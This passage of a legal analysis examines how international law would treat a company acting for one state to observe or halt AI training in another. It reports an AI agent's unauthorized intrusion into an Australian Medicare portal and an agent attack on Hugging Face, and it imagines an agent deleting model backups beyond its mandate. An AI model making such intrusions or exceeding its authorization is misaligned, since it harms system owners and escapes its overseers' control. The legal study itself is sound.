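An intrusion in June 2026 shows how a government reacts when no state has authorized the company. In an internal OpenAI evaluation, an AI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending in Australia. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament.

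The agent got the portal's server to carry out its instructions without using an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. Apart from creating the test file, the agent did roughly what Company A would do if it entered the laboratory's systems only to observe.

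OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. On 10 September, it emailed the Australian agency responsible for Medicare at an address for security tips from the public, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of the country's "extreme concern". He called both the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A government taskforce began to examine whether anyone had committed a crime, and Albanese said the inquiry would consider whether to involve the police. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes his deputy, Richard Marles, describing the impact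 as "relatively minor". The investigation would also cover why official systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). By December the incident had strengthened the case for an AI safety law that the government plans for 2027.

Australia did not publicly claim that the United States was responsible, and the attribution rules would have given it little basis for doing so. OpenAI was not exercising public authority or following US instructions, and the US government did not adopt the agent's conduct as its own. The US government is also very unlikely to have knowingly allowed the intrusion, since OpenAI itself seems to have discovered it only weeks later. If a US agency had ordered the same intrusion, Albanese would have had to raise it with the US president as an act by one ally against another.

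A mandate could also make a prosecution easier. Australia's offence of unauthorized access to restricted data requires that the offender intended the access and knew it was unauthorized. OpenAI says its models took actions it did not intend, so prosecutors may find intent hard to prove in its case. But Company A's engineers would have intended every step, and X's written approval would be evidence of that intent.

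### What the company still answers for

Even though X is responsible for the operation, the people who carried it out are responsible too. In July 1985, French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour and killed a photographer on board. France eventually admitted that its secret service had done it, apologized, and paid New Zealand seven million dollars. A New Zealand court meanwhile sentenced two of the agents to ten years in prison for manslaughter. Under the UN Secretary-General's settlement, they were to spend three years at a French base in the Pacific instead, but France broke the settlement by bringing them home early. The two agents were serving officers, and their government admitted giving the orders. Contractors would have no stronger claim to immunity, and their government might deny any connection with them.

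A company sued in a foreign court may try to claim its client state's immunity. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments spyware called Pegasus. In 2019 WhatsApp sued it in California for using WhatsApp's servers to send malicious code to about 1,400 phones. NSO claimed immunity, arguing that it had acted as an agent of foreign states. Judge Danielle Forrest (2021), writing for a federal appeals court in *WhatsApp v. NSO Group Technologies*, rejected that argument. She explained that the American statute on foreign state immunity covers foreign states, their organs and companies they mostly own, and that a private firm outside that definition does not gain immunity by working for a government.

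The ruling binds only certain American courts. British law offers more protection in principle, since it can give immunity to a body separate from the state for acts in the exercise of sovereign authority. But in 2022 an English court allowed a Saudi dissident in London to sue Saudi Arabia itself over Pegasus spyware on his phones. Y's courts would apply Y's own law to Company A, and they would probably be reluctant to grant it immunity.

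After NSO's immunity defence failed, Judge Phyllis Hamilton found the company liable to WhatsApp in December 2024, and a jury awarded about $167 million in punitive damages the following May. In October 2025 she reduced those damages to $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. In December 2025 she refused to suspend the ban during an appeal against it and the final judgment of $4,447,190, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). The Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) reports that NSO has appealed against the liability findings, the damages and the injunction.

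Enforcing the ban has been harder than winning it. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, announced in *Fighting Spyware* (2026) that it was asking the court to hold NSO in contempt for new attempts to trick users and for setting up test accounts. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Hamilton refused on 16 October 2026 because the evidence was not clear and convincing. WhatsApp had relied on one security engineer and withheld details of how he had traced the accounts, fearing that spyware companies would learn from them. An AI laboratory suing Company A might be similarly reluctant to describe its network in open court.

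Individual victims have had less success. In September 2026 the federal court in northern California dismissed a suit against NSO by journalists from El Faro, a Central American news organization. The journalists' lawyers say they will appeal (Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*).

At home, A would hope that its government contract protected it. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the US Supreme Court voted six to three to limit that protection. Fluor, a military contractor, was responsible for supervising an Afghan employee at Bagram Airfield who turned out to be a Taliban operative. In 2016, he killed five people with a bomb he had built at the base. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted him and was permanently injured, sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts dismissed the suit because it arose from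 combat activities under military command.

The Supreme Court reinstated Hencely's lawsuit. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a contractor has a defence when it is sued for doing precisely what the government asked and the government had validly conferred the authority to do it. Hencely was suing over conduct that the military had neither ordered nor authorized, and that allegedly broke its instructions. Thomas also cited the case of Captain Little, a naval officer who seized a Danish ship on orders from the Secretary of the Navy. The orders exceeded the President's powers under the statute, and in 1804 the Court made Little pay the owner damages even though he had acted in good faith.

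Little's case could hurt a company that joins the American programme, because the exemption in the hacking statute may not cover contractors. If it doesn't, A could obey every instruction and still lose the defence, since nobody had validly authorized the break-in. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that suits like Hencely's would let juries judge military decisions and lawyers demand sensitive documents. A suit over a secret cyber operation would raise both problems, and the government might ask the court to end the case to protect state secrets. Congress could settle the question of contractors' liability by statute, as it has for those that carried out atomic weapons tests.

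### When the AI agent exceeds the mandate

Suppose X has approved a remote halt, and A gives the job to an AI agent. The agent finds that the laboratory keeps backup copies of its model with a cloud provider in state Z. It breaks into the provider's systems and deletes the copies. Nobody at A or in X's government told it to do this, and the approval covered only Y.

If A holds public authority under Article 5, X is also responsible to Z. Under Article 7 of the UN General Assembly text, an act by a body exercising such authority remains the state's act "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". X's responsibility is less certain if A merely follows instructions under Article 8. The Commission's commentary distinguishes conduct incidental to the mission from conduct that clearly went beyond it, and says that a state giving lawful instructions does not generally assume the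 risk that a private party will carry them out unlawfully. However, a state with effective control of the operation remains responsible even when someone ignores a particular instruction. Deleting the backups served the mission and happened during an operation that X was supervising, so Z would have the better argument.

These rules were written for people and organizations, and no international court has applied them to an autonomous agent. The simplest approach is to treat the agent as A's equipment. If a state fires a missile that veers off course, the strike is still that state's act. The general rules on state responsibility do not require intent, although some specific obligations do. X might plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made it impossible to meet its obligations, but that defence fails if the state assumed the risk. After the Medicare intrusion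 and the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, X could hardly claim that it could not have foreseen an agent bypassing a barrier to finish its task.

The agent's overreach would also weaken A's position in an American court, because after *Hencely* A could not claim that it had only done what the government asked. X and A could therefore both be liable for a decision that neither had made. They would have good reason to limit the agent to named systems and to require a person's approval before it did anything irreversible.

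### Responsibility under a Security Council mandate

If the Security Council authorized the operation, X might argue that the United Nations should answer for it. The European Court of Human Rights accepted a similar argument in *Behrami and Saramati* (2007), which dealt with two complaints from Kosovo. In March 2000, some boys there found unexploded cluster bomblets from NATO's air campaign. One exploded, killing Gadaf Behrami and badly injuring his brother. Their family complained that French troops had failed to mark or clear the site. In the other case, Ruzhdi Saramati complained that the NATO-led force had detained him without proper judicial review.

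The Court held that the UN mission in Kosovo was responsible for clearing the bomblets, and that the mission's failure to do so was attributable to the UN. It also attributed Saramati's detention to the UN, even though NATO commanders had ordered it, because the Security Council had retained "ultimate authority and control" over the force. The Court dismissed both complaints because the UN is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. Many lawyers criticized the result. The Council had authorized the force and received reports from it, but had no say in whether soldiers detained a particular man.

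Four years later the same court reached a different result in *Al-Jedda v. United Kingdom*. British forces in Basra had held Hilal Al-Jedda for more than three years without charge, and Britain argued that they were acting under a Council resolution. The Court found that the Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority and control over the troops, so the detention was Britain's act. It also refused to read the resolution as an order to detain people indefinitely without charge. A state can rely on a Council resolution to justify interfering with basic rights only if the resolution clearly authorizes it.

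More than one party can be responsible for the same act. At Srebrenica, Dutch peacekeepers under UN command made Muslim men leave their compound, and Bosnian Serb forces then killed them. Hasan Nuhanović, an interpreter who lost his father and brother, sued the Netherlands. The Dutch Supreme Court held in 2013 that the peacekeepers' conduct could be attributed to the Netherlands even if it was also attributable to the UN. The families could not sue the UN because it is immune in national courts.

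The International Law Commission's 2011 Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations cover authorizations. Under Article 17, an organization is responsible if it circumvents one of its own obligations by requiring its members to do something that would be wrongful if the organization did it. The same applies if it authorizes the act and a member acts because of the authorization. These articles rest on much less practice than the Commission's articles on state responsibility, and several international organizations disputed parts of them.

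If the Council validly authorized X to halt the training and X sent A to do it, the halt would not violate Y's sovereignty, so neither X nor the UN would owe Y anything on that ground. Article 17 might matter if the Council had authorized an operation that was bound to shut down a hospital using the same data centre. The Council did not authorize deleting the backups in Z, so Article 17 would not cover the deletion, and X, not the UN, would be responsible for it.

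Article 17 also covers only decisions and authorizations addressed to states and international organizations. If the Council authorized Company A directly, the UN might instead be responsible under the ordinary rule for its agents, which include any person or body that it charges with carrying out one of its functions. Permission to act may not make A an agent, especially if the UN neither instructs nor supervises it. Even if A were an agent, the UN's immunity would keep the laboratory's owners from suing the UN in a national court, so they would probably sue A.

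## What a coalition of states could add

If forty governments agreed with state X that the training in state Y had to stop, their agreement would place no new legal obligations on Y. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it unless that state agrees. The forty governments could promise not to prosecute Company A's engineers, but none of them has a right to enter Y that it could pass on to X or Company A.

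A large coalition can help create customary law, which binds even states that have signed no treaty. A customary rule requires widespread practice by states that believe the law permits or requires that practice. A state that persistently objects while the rule is forming can exempt itself, and Y would presumably do so. So unless the Security Council acts, X and its allies need either Y's consent or a legal ground for intruding without it.

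### Consent and treaties

If Y agreed to the operation, A would not breach Y's sovereignty as long as it kept to what Y had allowed. Someone entitled to speak for Y must give the consent, and Y can withdraw it. Congo had let Ugandan troops fight rebels near the border between the two countries, but the International Court of Justice held in 2005 that this consent had ended by 8 August 1998 at the latest. Congo needed no formal procedure to withdraw it, and the Ugandan troops who stayed were there unlawfully.

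Y might also have consented in advance by joining a treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, and that state may not refuse. No member is known to have used this power. A similar clause in an AI treaty could permit A's second action, observing the training, if the treaty allowed inspectors to work remotely and a company to supply them.

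Permission to halt the training or destroy the hardware would need much plainer wording. When Cyprus became independent in 1960, it accepted a treaty that let Greece, Turkey and Britain "take action" to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey relied on those words when it invaded in 1974 after a coup backed by the Greek junta, but Cyprus denies that the treaty permitted force. Y could also withdraw from such a treaty before anyone used it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003.

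### Self-defence

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments think this includes an imminent attack. The usual test for imminence comes from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and set the ship on fire. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

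The training run in Y would fail this test because the laboratory does not plan to attack anyone. Even if its system later escaped and shut down power stations abroad, lawyers would disagree about whether anyone had committed an armed attack, since Y would not have directed the system against anyone. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice gave weight to whether Iran had aimed specifically at American ships.

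Governments have nevertheless bombed facilities because of what they might later produce. In June 1981 Israel destroyed the Osirak nuclear reactor near Baghdad, saying that Iraq would use it to make bombs. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack and said Iraq was entitled to redress. In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites and told the Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. Many international lawyers rejected that claim, but the Council, where the United States has a veto, did not condemn the strikes. X could cite the second case as a sign that some governments now take a broader view of imminence. But both cases concerned a hostile state's suspected weapons programme, whereas Y's laboratory is private and isn't building a weapon.

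Adding states to the coalition would not give it a right to collective self-defence, because no state has been attacked. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua* that the victim of an armed attack must declare that it has been attacked and ask for help before other states can use force to defend it.

### Countermeasures

X could take countermeasures against Y only if Y had first broken an obligation, and no general treaty forbids states from hosting dangerous AI training. X would probably point to the duty to prevent serious harm to other countries. A state can break parts of that duty before any harm occurs. In 2015 the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica had acted unlawfully by building a road along its border with Nicaragua without first assessing the environmental risk, although Nicaragua had not proved significant damage. X could argue that Y had likewise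 let the training go ahead without a proper risk assessment. No international court has applied these rules to AI.

If that argument succeeded, X could send A to observe or halt the training to press Y to carry out the assessment. The halt would have to be reversible, so A should leave the saved copies of the model intact. Destroying the hardware would not qualify as a countermeasure if it amounted to a use of force. If a court later found that Y had done nothing wrong, X's countermeasure would be unlawful.

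When a danger threatens every country equally, no single state is clearly the injured one. The International Law Commission's articles allow any state to demand that a wrongdoer comply with obligations owed to the whole international community. They leave open whether a state that was not injured may also take countermeasures.

Governments disagree about whether states may take countermeasures to support the victim of a cyber operation. Kersti Kaljulaid, then Estonia's president, said in 2019 that they could. France rejected the idea a few months later. Canada said in 2022 that it did not yet see enough state practice to support it, while Costa Rica accepted it in 2023. Outside cyberspace, governments froze roughly $300 billion in Russian central bank assets after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which suggests that they are increasingly willing to act for a victim. But Ukraine was an obvious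 victim and wanted the help. Even on Estonia's view, the coalition would have to find a state that Y had already wronged.

### Necessity

The plea of necessity suits X best, because it does not require Y to have done anything wrong. A state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community, and the state relying on necessity must not have contributed to the danger.

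The International Law Commission's commentary discusses the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, just outside British waters. After other methods had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. Acting against a laboratory on another state's territory would be much harder to justify than bombing a leaking wreck at sea.

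"Imminent" has a broader meaning in a plea of necessity than in self-defence. Hungary had abandoned its part of a dam project on the Danube, partly because it feared for Budapest's drinking water. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity because the dangers were too uncertain, but said that a distant peril may count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Yudkowsky might describe unsafe AGI in those terms, but many AI researchers would not, and a judge would hesitate to call a danger certain when experts disagree about it.

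If public testing institutes in twenty countries had examined the laboratory's earlier models and independently reached the same conclusion, X's plea would be much stronger than if it relied on A alone. The allies would also have to show that cutting off chips or negotiating with Y could not work in time. Y could reply that X helped cause the danger by letting A race the laboratory to build the same kind of system.

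Several governments accept that necessity can justify cyber operations. Germany said in 2021 that, in narrow circumstances, a state could invoke necessity to respond to a malicious cyber operation even without grounds for countermeasures or self-defence. So X has an arguable case for observing the training, and a weaker one for halting it, because that would damage Y's interests more. X might still owe compensation. Most lawyers think that necessity cannot excuse an unlawful use of force, so it would not cover destroying the hardware.

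### Regional organizations

A coalition might act through a permanent body such as the African Union or the Organization of American States (OAS). Article 53 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council use regional bodies to carry out its decisions, but forbids them to take "enforcement action" without the Council's authorization. Their members cannot waive this rule by treaty, because the Charter prevails over their other treaties.

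Governments have sometimes acted without first asking the Security Council for authorization. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Organization of American States recommended that its members stop Soviet missiles from reaching Cuba, and the US Navy began intercepting ships. American lawyers argued that the recommendation was not enforcement action, which would have required the Council's authorization, because it obliged nobody to act. They also argued that the Council had tacitly approved by not objecting, but this argument is weak because the United States could have vetoed any objection. West African states sent troops into Liberia's civil war in August 1990 without authorization, and the Council praised their efforts five months later. A coalition that halted a foreign AI project's training could hope for similar treatment, but its action would be legally doubtful until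 the Council responded.

Refusing supplies is easier. In 1960 the OAS imposed economic sanctions on the Dominican Republic. The Soviet Union wanted the Security Council to approve them formally, which would have implied that they needed approval, but the Council only took note of them. A regional body can therefore probably tell its members to stop selling to the laboratory. Having more states involved also helps most here, because chipmaking depends on companies in several countries, including the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan, and the laboratory could not easily replace them all.

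### Kosovo, 1999

Kosovo was a province of Serbia, then part of Yugoslavia, with a mostly ethnic Albanian population. Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader, took away most of its self-government in 1989, and by 1998 an Albanian guerrilla army was fighting the Yugoslav forces. Those forces burned villages and drove out hundreds of thousands of people. In three resolutions under Chapter VII that year, the Security Council demanded an end to the violence but did not authorize force, which Russia and China opposed.

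In January 1999, international monitors found the bodies of about 45 Albanians in the village of Račak. Peace talks at Rambouillet failed in March when Yugoslavia refused to sign. NATO, which then had 19 members, began bombing on 24 March without authorization from the Council. Two days later, Russia proposed a resolution demanding that NATO stop. Russia, China and Namibia voted for it, and the other twelve members voted against.

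The campaign lasted 78 days. Yugoslav forces and Serbian paramilitaries killed about 10,000 people, by some estimates, and drove more than 800,000 out of the province, most of them after the bombing began. NATO bombs killed about 500 civilians, according to Human Rights Watch, and three people in the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Milošević gave way in June. The Council then authorized an international force for Kosovo in Resolution 1244, but it did not approve the bombing retroactively. Yugoslavia had sued Belgium and nine other NATO members, and Belgium argued necessity in its defense. The International Court dismissed all the cases for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the bombing had been lawful.

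In 2000, the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, which the Swedish government initiated, concluded that the intervention was "illegal but legitimate". The bombing was illegal because the Council had not approved it. The commission considered it legitimate because diplomacy had been exhausted and the bombing freed most of the population from a long period of oppression. It wanted governments to close the gap between law and legitimacy by agreeing on conditions for future interventions.

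Many governments rejected that reasoning. In April 2000 the Group of 77, which represented more than 130 developing countries, denied that there was any right of humanitarian intervention. Critics also questioned whether diplomacy had been exhausted, because a military annex to the Rambouillet text would have given NATO troops free passage throughout Yugoslavia, which no Yugoslav government was likely to accept. The commission itself acknowledged that the bombing had created conditions that made the mass expulsions feasible. Some worried that other states would follow NATO's example. Bruno Simma, a German international lawyer, wrote in 1999 that only "a thin red line" separated NATO's action from legality, but warned against making it a precedent. Vladimir Putin mentioned the bombing of Belgrade when he announced the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

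X and its allies would find it harder to justify their operation than NATO did in Kosovo. By March 1999 the Security Council had already called the situation there a threat to peace, and reporters had seen the refugees. In Y nobody has yet been harmed, so other governments would have to trust a forecast. If the operation succeeded, nobody could easily prove that the danger had been real.

### Two proposals for AI

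*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft is by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Members would not develop superintelligence, and would accept limits on AI training and inspections to verify compliance. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a moratorium and borrowed principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

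Under the NPT, nuclear powers promise not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons. The 2025 draft would require more, because its drafters think the world must not allow even one escape. Each member would have to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" by other members to prevent development in non-member states. This would help A if X sent it into the laboratory. If the members considered that reasonable, they would have promised not to obstruct it, for instance by arresting A's engineers.

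The promise would not bind Y unless Y joined. The draft also allows only members to carry out certain AI activities or own chips that could lead to superintelligence. Members can enforce this by refusing to sell to non-members, but they cannot take away Y's right to allow such work on its own territory. If Y joined and then let the laboratory continue, it would breach the treaty, and that breach would be the prior wrongful act that the other members need to justify countermeasures. Article I gives these tasks to states, so A could take part only on a member's behalf.

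*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes what rival states would do without such an agreement. They might begin by spying on a project, then covertly sabotage its training, launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb its data centres. Those steps roughly match A's last three actions. States carry them out, and AI companies appear mostly as owners of the targets.

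States may behave as the three predict, but that would not make their behavior lawful. States spy on each other constantly and seldom claim a legal right to do it. Sabotage that governments hide or deny does little to create customary law, because custom depends partly on what states openly claim they may do.

### Comsat and Intelsat

Neither proposal gives a company a formal role, but a treaty can do so. In 1962 Congress authorized the creation of a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to build a worldwide satellite network with other countries. Comsat raised $200 million in 1964 by selling half its shares to telecommunications companies and half to the public. The US President appointed three of its fifteen directors.

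That August, the United States and other governments set up Intelsat to own the satellites jointly. The governments signed one agreement, and each could designate a public or private body to sign a second agreement on finances and operations. The United States designated Comsat, which initially owned about 61 percent of Intelsat and managed the system. Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went into orbit in April 1965.

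The role gave Comsat some legal protection, and Company A would want the same. When a competitor sued Comsat under American antitrust law, a federal appeals court held in 1991 that it was immune for what it did as the US representative in Intelsat, but not for its ordinary business of selling communications services.

Comsat's tasks did not include stopping anyone else's satellites. It had no power to enter another country, inspect equipment there or shut it down, and members decided who ran the ground stations on their territory. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival, Intersputnik, with its allies in 1971, which Intelsat had no authority to prevent. An AI treaty could similarly designate A to test members' models or run a shared monitoring system, but that would not entitle A to act against a laboratory in a country that had not joined.

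### The US-China dialogue

The coalition in the 2025 draft would need Washington and Beijing to work together, and so far they have agreed mainly to talk. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, says that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led a first discussion of AI in September 2026. During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They did not agree on a name for the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, in which the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue".

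According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments planned another round of talks for 27 November, but its outcome does not seem to be public.

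Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account was more cautious, mentioning human control of AI but no limits on military systems, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

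Nothing the two governments have announced lets either act inside the other's territory. But the channel could help X get the consent it lacks. If X were the United States and Y were China, American officials could send Beijing A's evidence and ask it to stop the training. The channel could also cause trouble for A. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that a likely trigger for an alert would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. If A used such an agent to observe the laboratory, Beijing could report that operation as an incident.

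Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow, VOA reports. Asked whether the US-China dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

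## Whether the Security Council could act against an AI project

The Security Council can authorize state X to act inside state Y without Y's consent, which no coalition can do. To do so, the Council would have to find that the laboratory threatens international peace, choose a measure against it, and adopt a resolution that no permanent member opposes. The UN Charter gives the Council wide discretion over the finding and the measure, so most attempts would fail at the vote.

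### Calling a training run a threat to the peace

Since the laboratory has attacked nobody, X would have to argue that the Council should find it a "threat to the peace" under Article 39 of the Charter, which doesn't define the term. In 1999 the Council found that the Taliban's refusal to hand over Osama bin Laden was a threat to the peace, and it imposed sanctions on them. A government can therefore face Chapter VII measures for what it lets a private group do, so the laboratory's private ownership would not protect Y.

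After 11 September 2001 the Council began to treat whole categories of danger as threats, wherever they arose. Seventeen days after the attacks, in Resolution 1373, it declared that any act of international terrorism threatens peace and ordered every state to make funding terrorism a crime. It took a similar approach to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, shortly after the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. The Council ordered every state to outlaw private attempts to get such weapons and to control exports of the materials. Britain assured other members that the resolution did not authorize anyone to enforce it on another country's territory.

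A similar resolution on AI could require every state to stop private developers from training powerful systems that independent experts had not found safe. The resolution would not by itself allow Company A to enter Y. But if Y let the laboratory continue such training, Y would breach a binding duty, and X would be much closer to meeting the requirement that countermeasures respond to an earlier breach.

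The Council broadened its idea of a threat further in September 2014, when Ebola had killed more than 2,500 people in West Africa. Resolution 2177 declared the outbreak a threat to international peace and security, although no government or armed group had caused it. One could argue that an AI system escaping from a laboratory would likewise be dangerous without anyone intending harm. However, the governments of Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea wanted help, and the Council mainly asked other states to send it and to lift travel restrictions, without invoking Chapter VII. The resolution is therefore good evidence that a threat need not be military, but it gives little evidence that the Council would force a government to give up something it wants to keep.

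The Council also does not always accept a broader idea of security. It did not pass a resolution on COVID-19 until July 2020, because the United States and China disagreed about whether to mention the World Health Organization. That resolution described the pandemic with the weaker phrase "likely to endanger" peace. Russia vetoed a resolution on climate change and security in December 2021.

Iran's nuclear programme is the closest precedent for stopping a technical project before it hurts anyone. In July 2006 the Council demanded in Resolution 1696 that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, including research and development, and it imposed sanctions that December. Iran had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors had already found that it had broken its reporting duties, although Iran said its work was peaceful and lawful. Y has broken no comparable AI treaty.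 This would make the case against Y harder politically, but it may not matter legally, because a threat to the peace does not have to be a violation of law.

The Council's freedom has some limits. In 1995 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, ruling on an early challenge by Duško Tadić, said the Council must stay within the purposes and principles of the Charter when it identifies a threat. But no court has a general power to annul the Council's decisions, so Y would have few ways to enforce those limits.

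### What would count as evidence

The Charter sets no standard of proof for Article 39, so each government decides for itself what evidence is enough. Many remember February 2003, when US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Council satellite photographs and played intercepted conversations to argue that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. Inspectors never found the stockpiles. The Council did not authorize the invasion, which the United States and Britain justified by earlier resolutions. If X presented secret intelligence about a laboratory in Y, some of it gathered by a competing company, other members would have good reason to be suspicious.

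In Iran's case the Council could rely on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who had visited the plants. AI has no equivalent agency. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, but the panel assesses research and has no power to enter a laboratory. *Aware but Unwired*, a study by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, finds that the Council lacks structured access to technical expertise on AI. It also describes the implications of AI for findings under Article 39 as "underdeveloped".

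X's best evidence would probably come from state-run testing institutes in countries with different interests, especially if those institutes had seen the laboratory's earlier models evade its controls. An actual incident abroad would help even more. OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions over five days when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Hugging Face's timeline, cited in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Records like these can show what a system has done more clearly than what a system still in training will do.

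But the Council can act without certainty or an imminent attack. In 2004 a panel advising the UN Secretary-General concluded that states with good arguments and evidence for preventive military action should take them to the Council, which could authorize the action. The Council is therefore a better route for X than self-defence or necessity, which depend much more on how imminent the danger is.

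Asking the Council to decide could also backfire. If X had threatened to attack the laboratory, Y could argue that X was the threat to the peace. Members who doubted the danger from the AI system might well agree, since a threatened attack on a data centre is much closer to the kind of threat the Charter was written to address.

### Choosing a measure

The Council could begin under Article 40, which covers provisional measures, by calling on Y to suspend the training while experts examined the system. Y could not object that its laboratories are a domestic matter, because the Charter's protection of domestic affairs does not prevent enforcement measures under Chapter VII. If Y refused, the Council could turn to Article 41, which covers measures "not involving the use of armed force", or to Article 42, which covers action by air, sea or land forces. It could go straight to Article 42 if it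 considered that measures under Article 41 would be inadequate.

A's first action, refusing to supply chips, cloud computing and models, falls under Article 41, which expressly mentions interrupting economic relations. The Council barred states from supplying Iran with enrichment equipment, and it could likewise bar them from supplying the laboratory with AI chips. Every UN member would then have to stop its own companies from selling them, whereas X alone cannot stop sales from other countries.

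Observing the training also fits Article 41. The article doesn't mention inspection, but its list of measures is only a set of examples, as the Yugoslavia tribunal held in the same 1995 ruling when it decided that the Council could create a court under the article. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Council required Iraq to admit weapons inspectors and let them fly over the country. The United States lent the inspectors a U-2 spy plane with American pilots. The Council could similarly order Y to open the laboratory's systems to examiners. Authorizing A to enter secretly would go further than the Iraqi precedent, because Iraq knew about the inspections and had formally accepted the ceasefire terms that required them.

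The remote halt is hard to classify. Article 41 allows the Council to interrupt "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", which easily covers the internet. States could comply by telling their own network operators to stop carrying the laboratory's traffic. But a training run takes place inside a data centre and could continue with its outside connections cut. To stop it, A would have to interfere with the machines, which goes well beyond cutting off their communications.

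Lawyers could classify this interference in two ways. If the test is whether it involves weapons or soldiers, the halt falls under Article 41, since A's engineers would use neither. If the test is its consequences, the halt might fall under Article 42 when the damage resembles that of an armed attack on the laboratory. A short interruption that leaves the saved model intact would be easy to defend under Article 41, but a halt that also shut down a hospital using the same data centre would be much harder to defend. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* accepts that the Council may authorize cyber operations both below and above the level of force, though the Council has never openly authorized one. The halt could therefore be lawful under either article.

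The classification matters because diplomats read the choice of article as a limit. Russia and China accepted sanctions on Iran and North Korea in resolutions that cited Article 41 partly to rule out any claim that the Council had approved military action. When the Council approves force, it usually permits "all necessary measures" or "all necessary means". That wording might let X move from halting the training to bombing the building, which Article 41 alone would not allow. The Council could avoid much of the argument by invoking Chapter VII as a whole and describing exactly which systems X may disrupt, for how long and with what side effects. Whether the Council could name Company A instead of X is a separate question.

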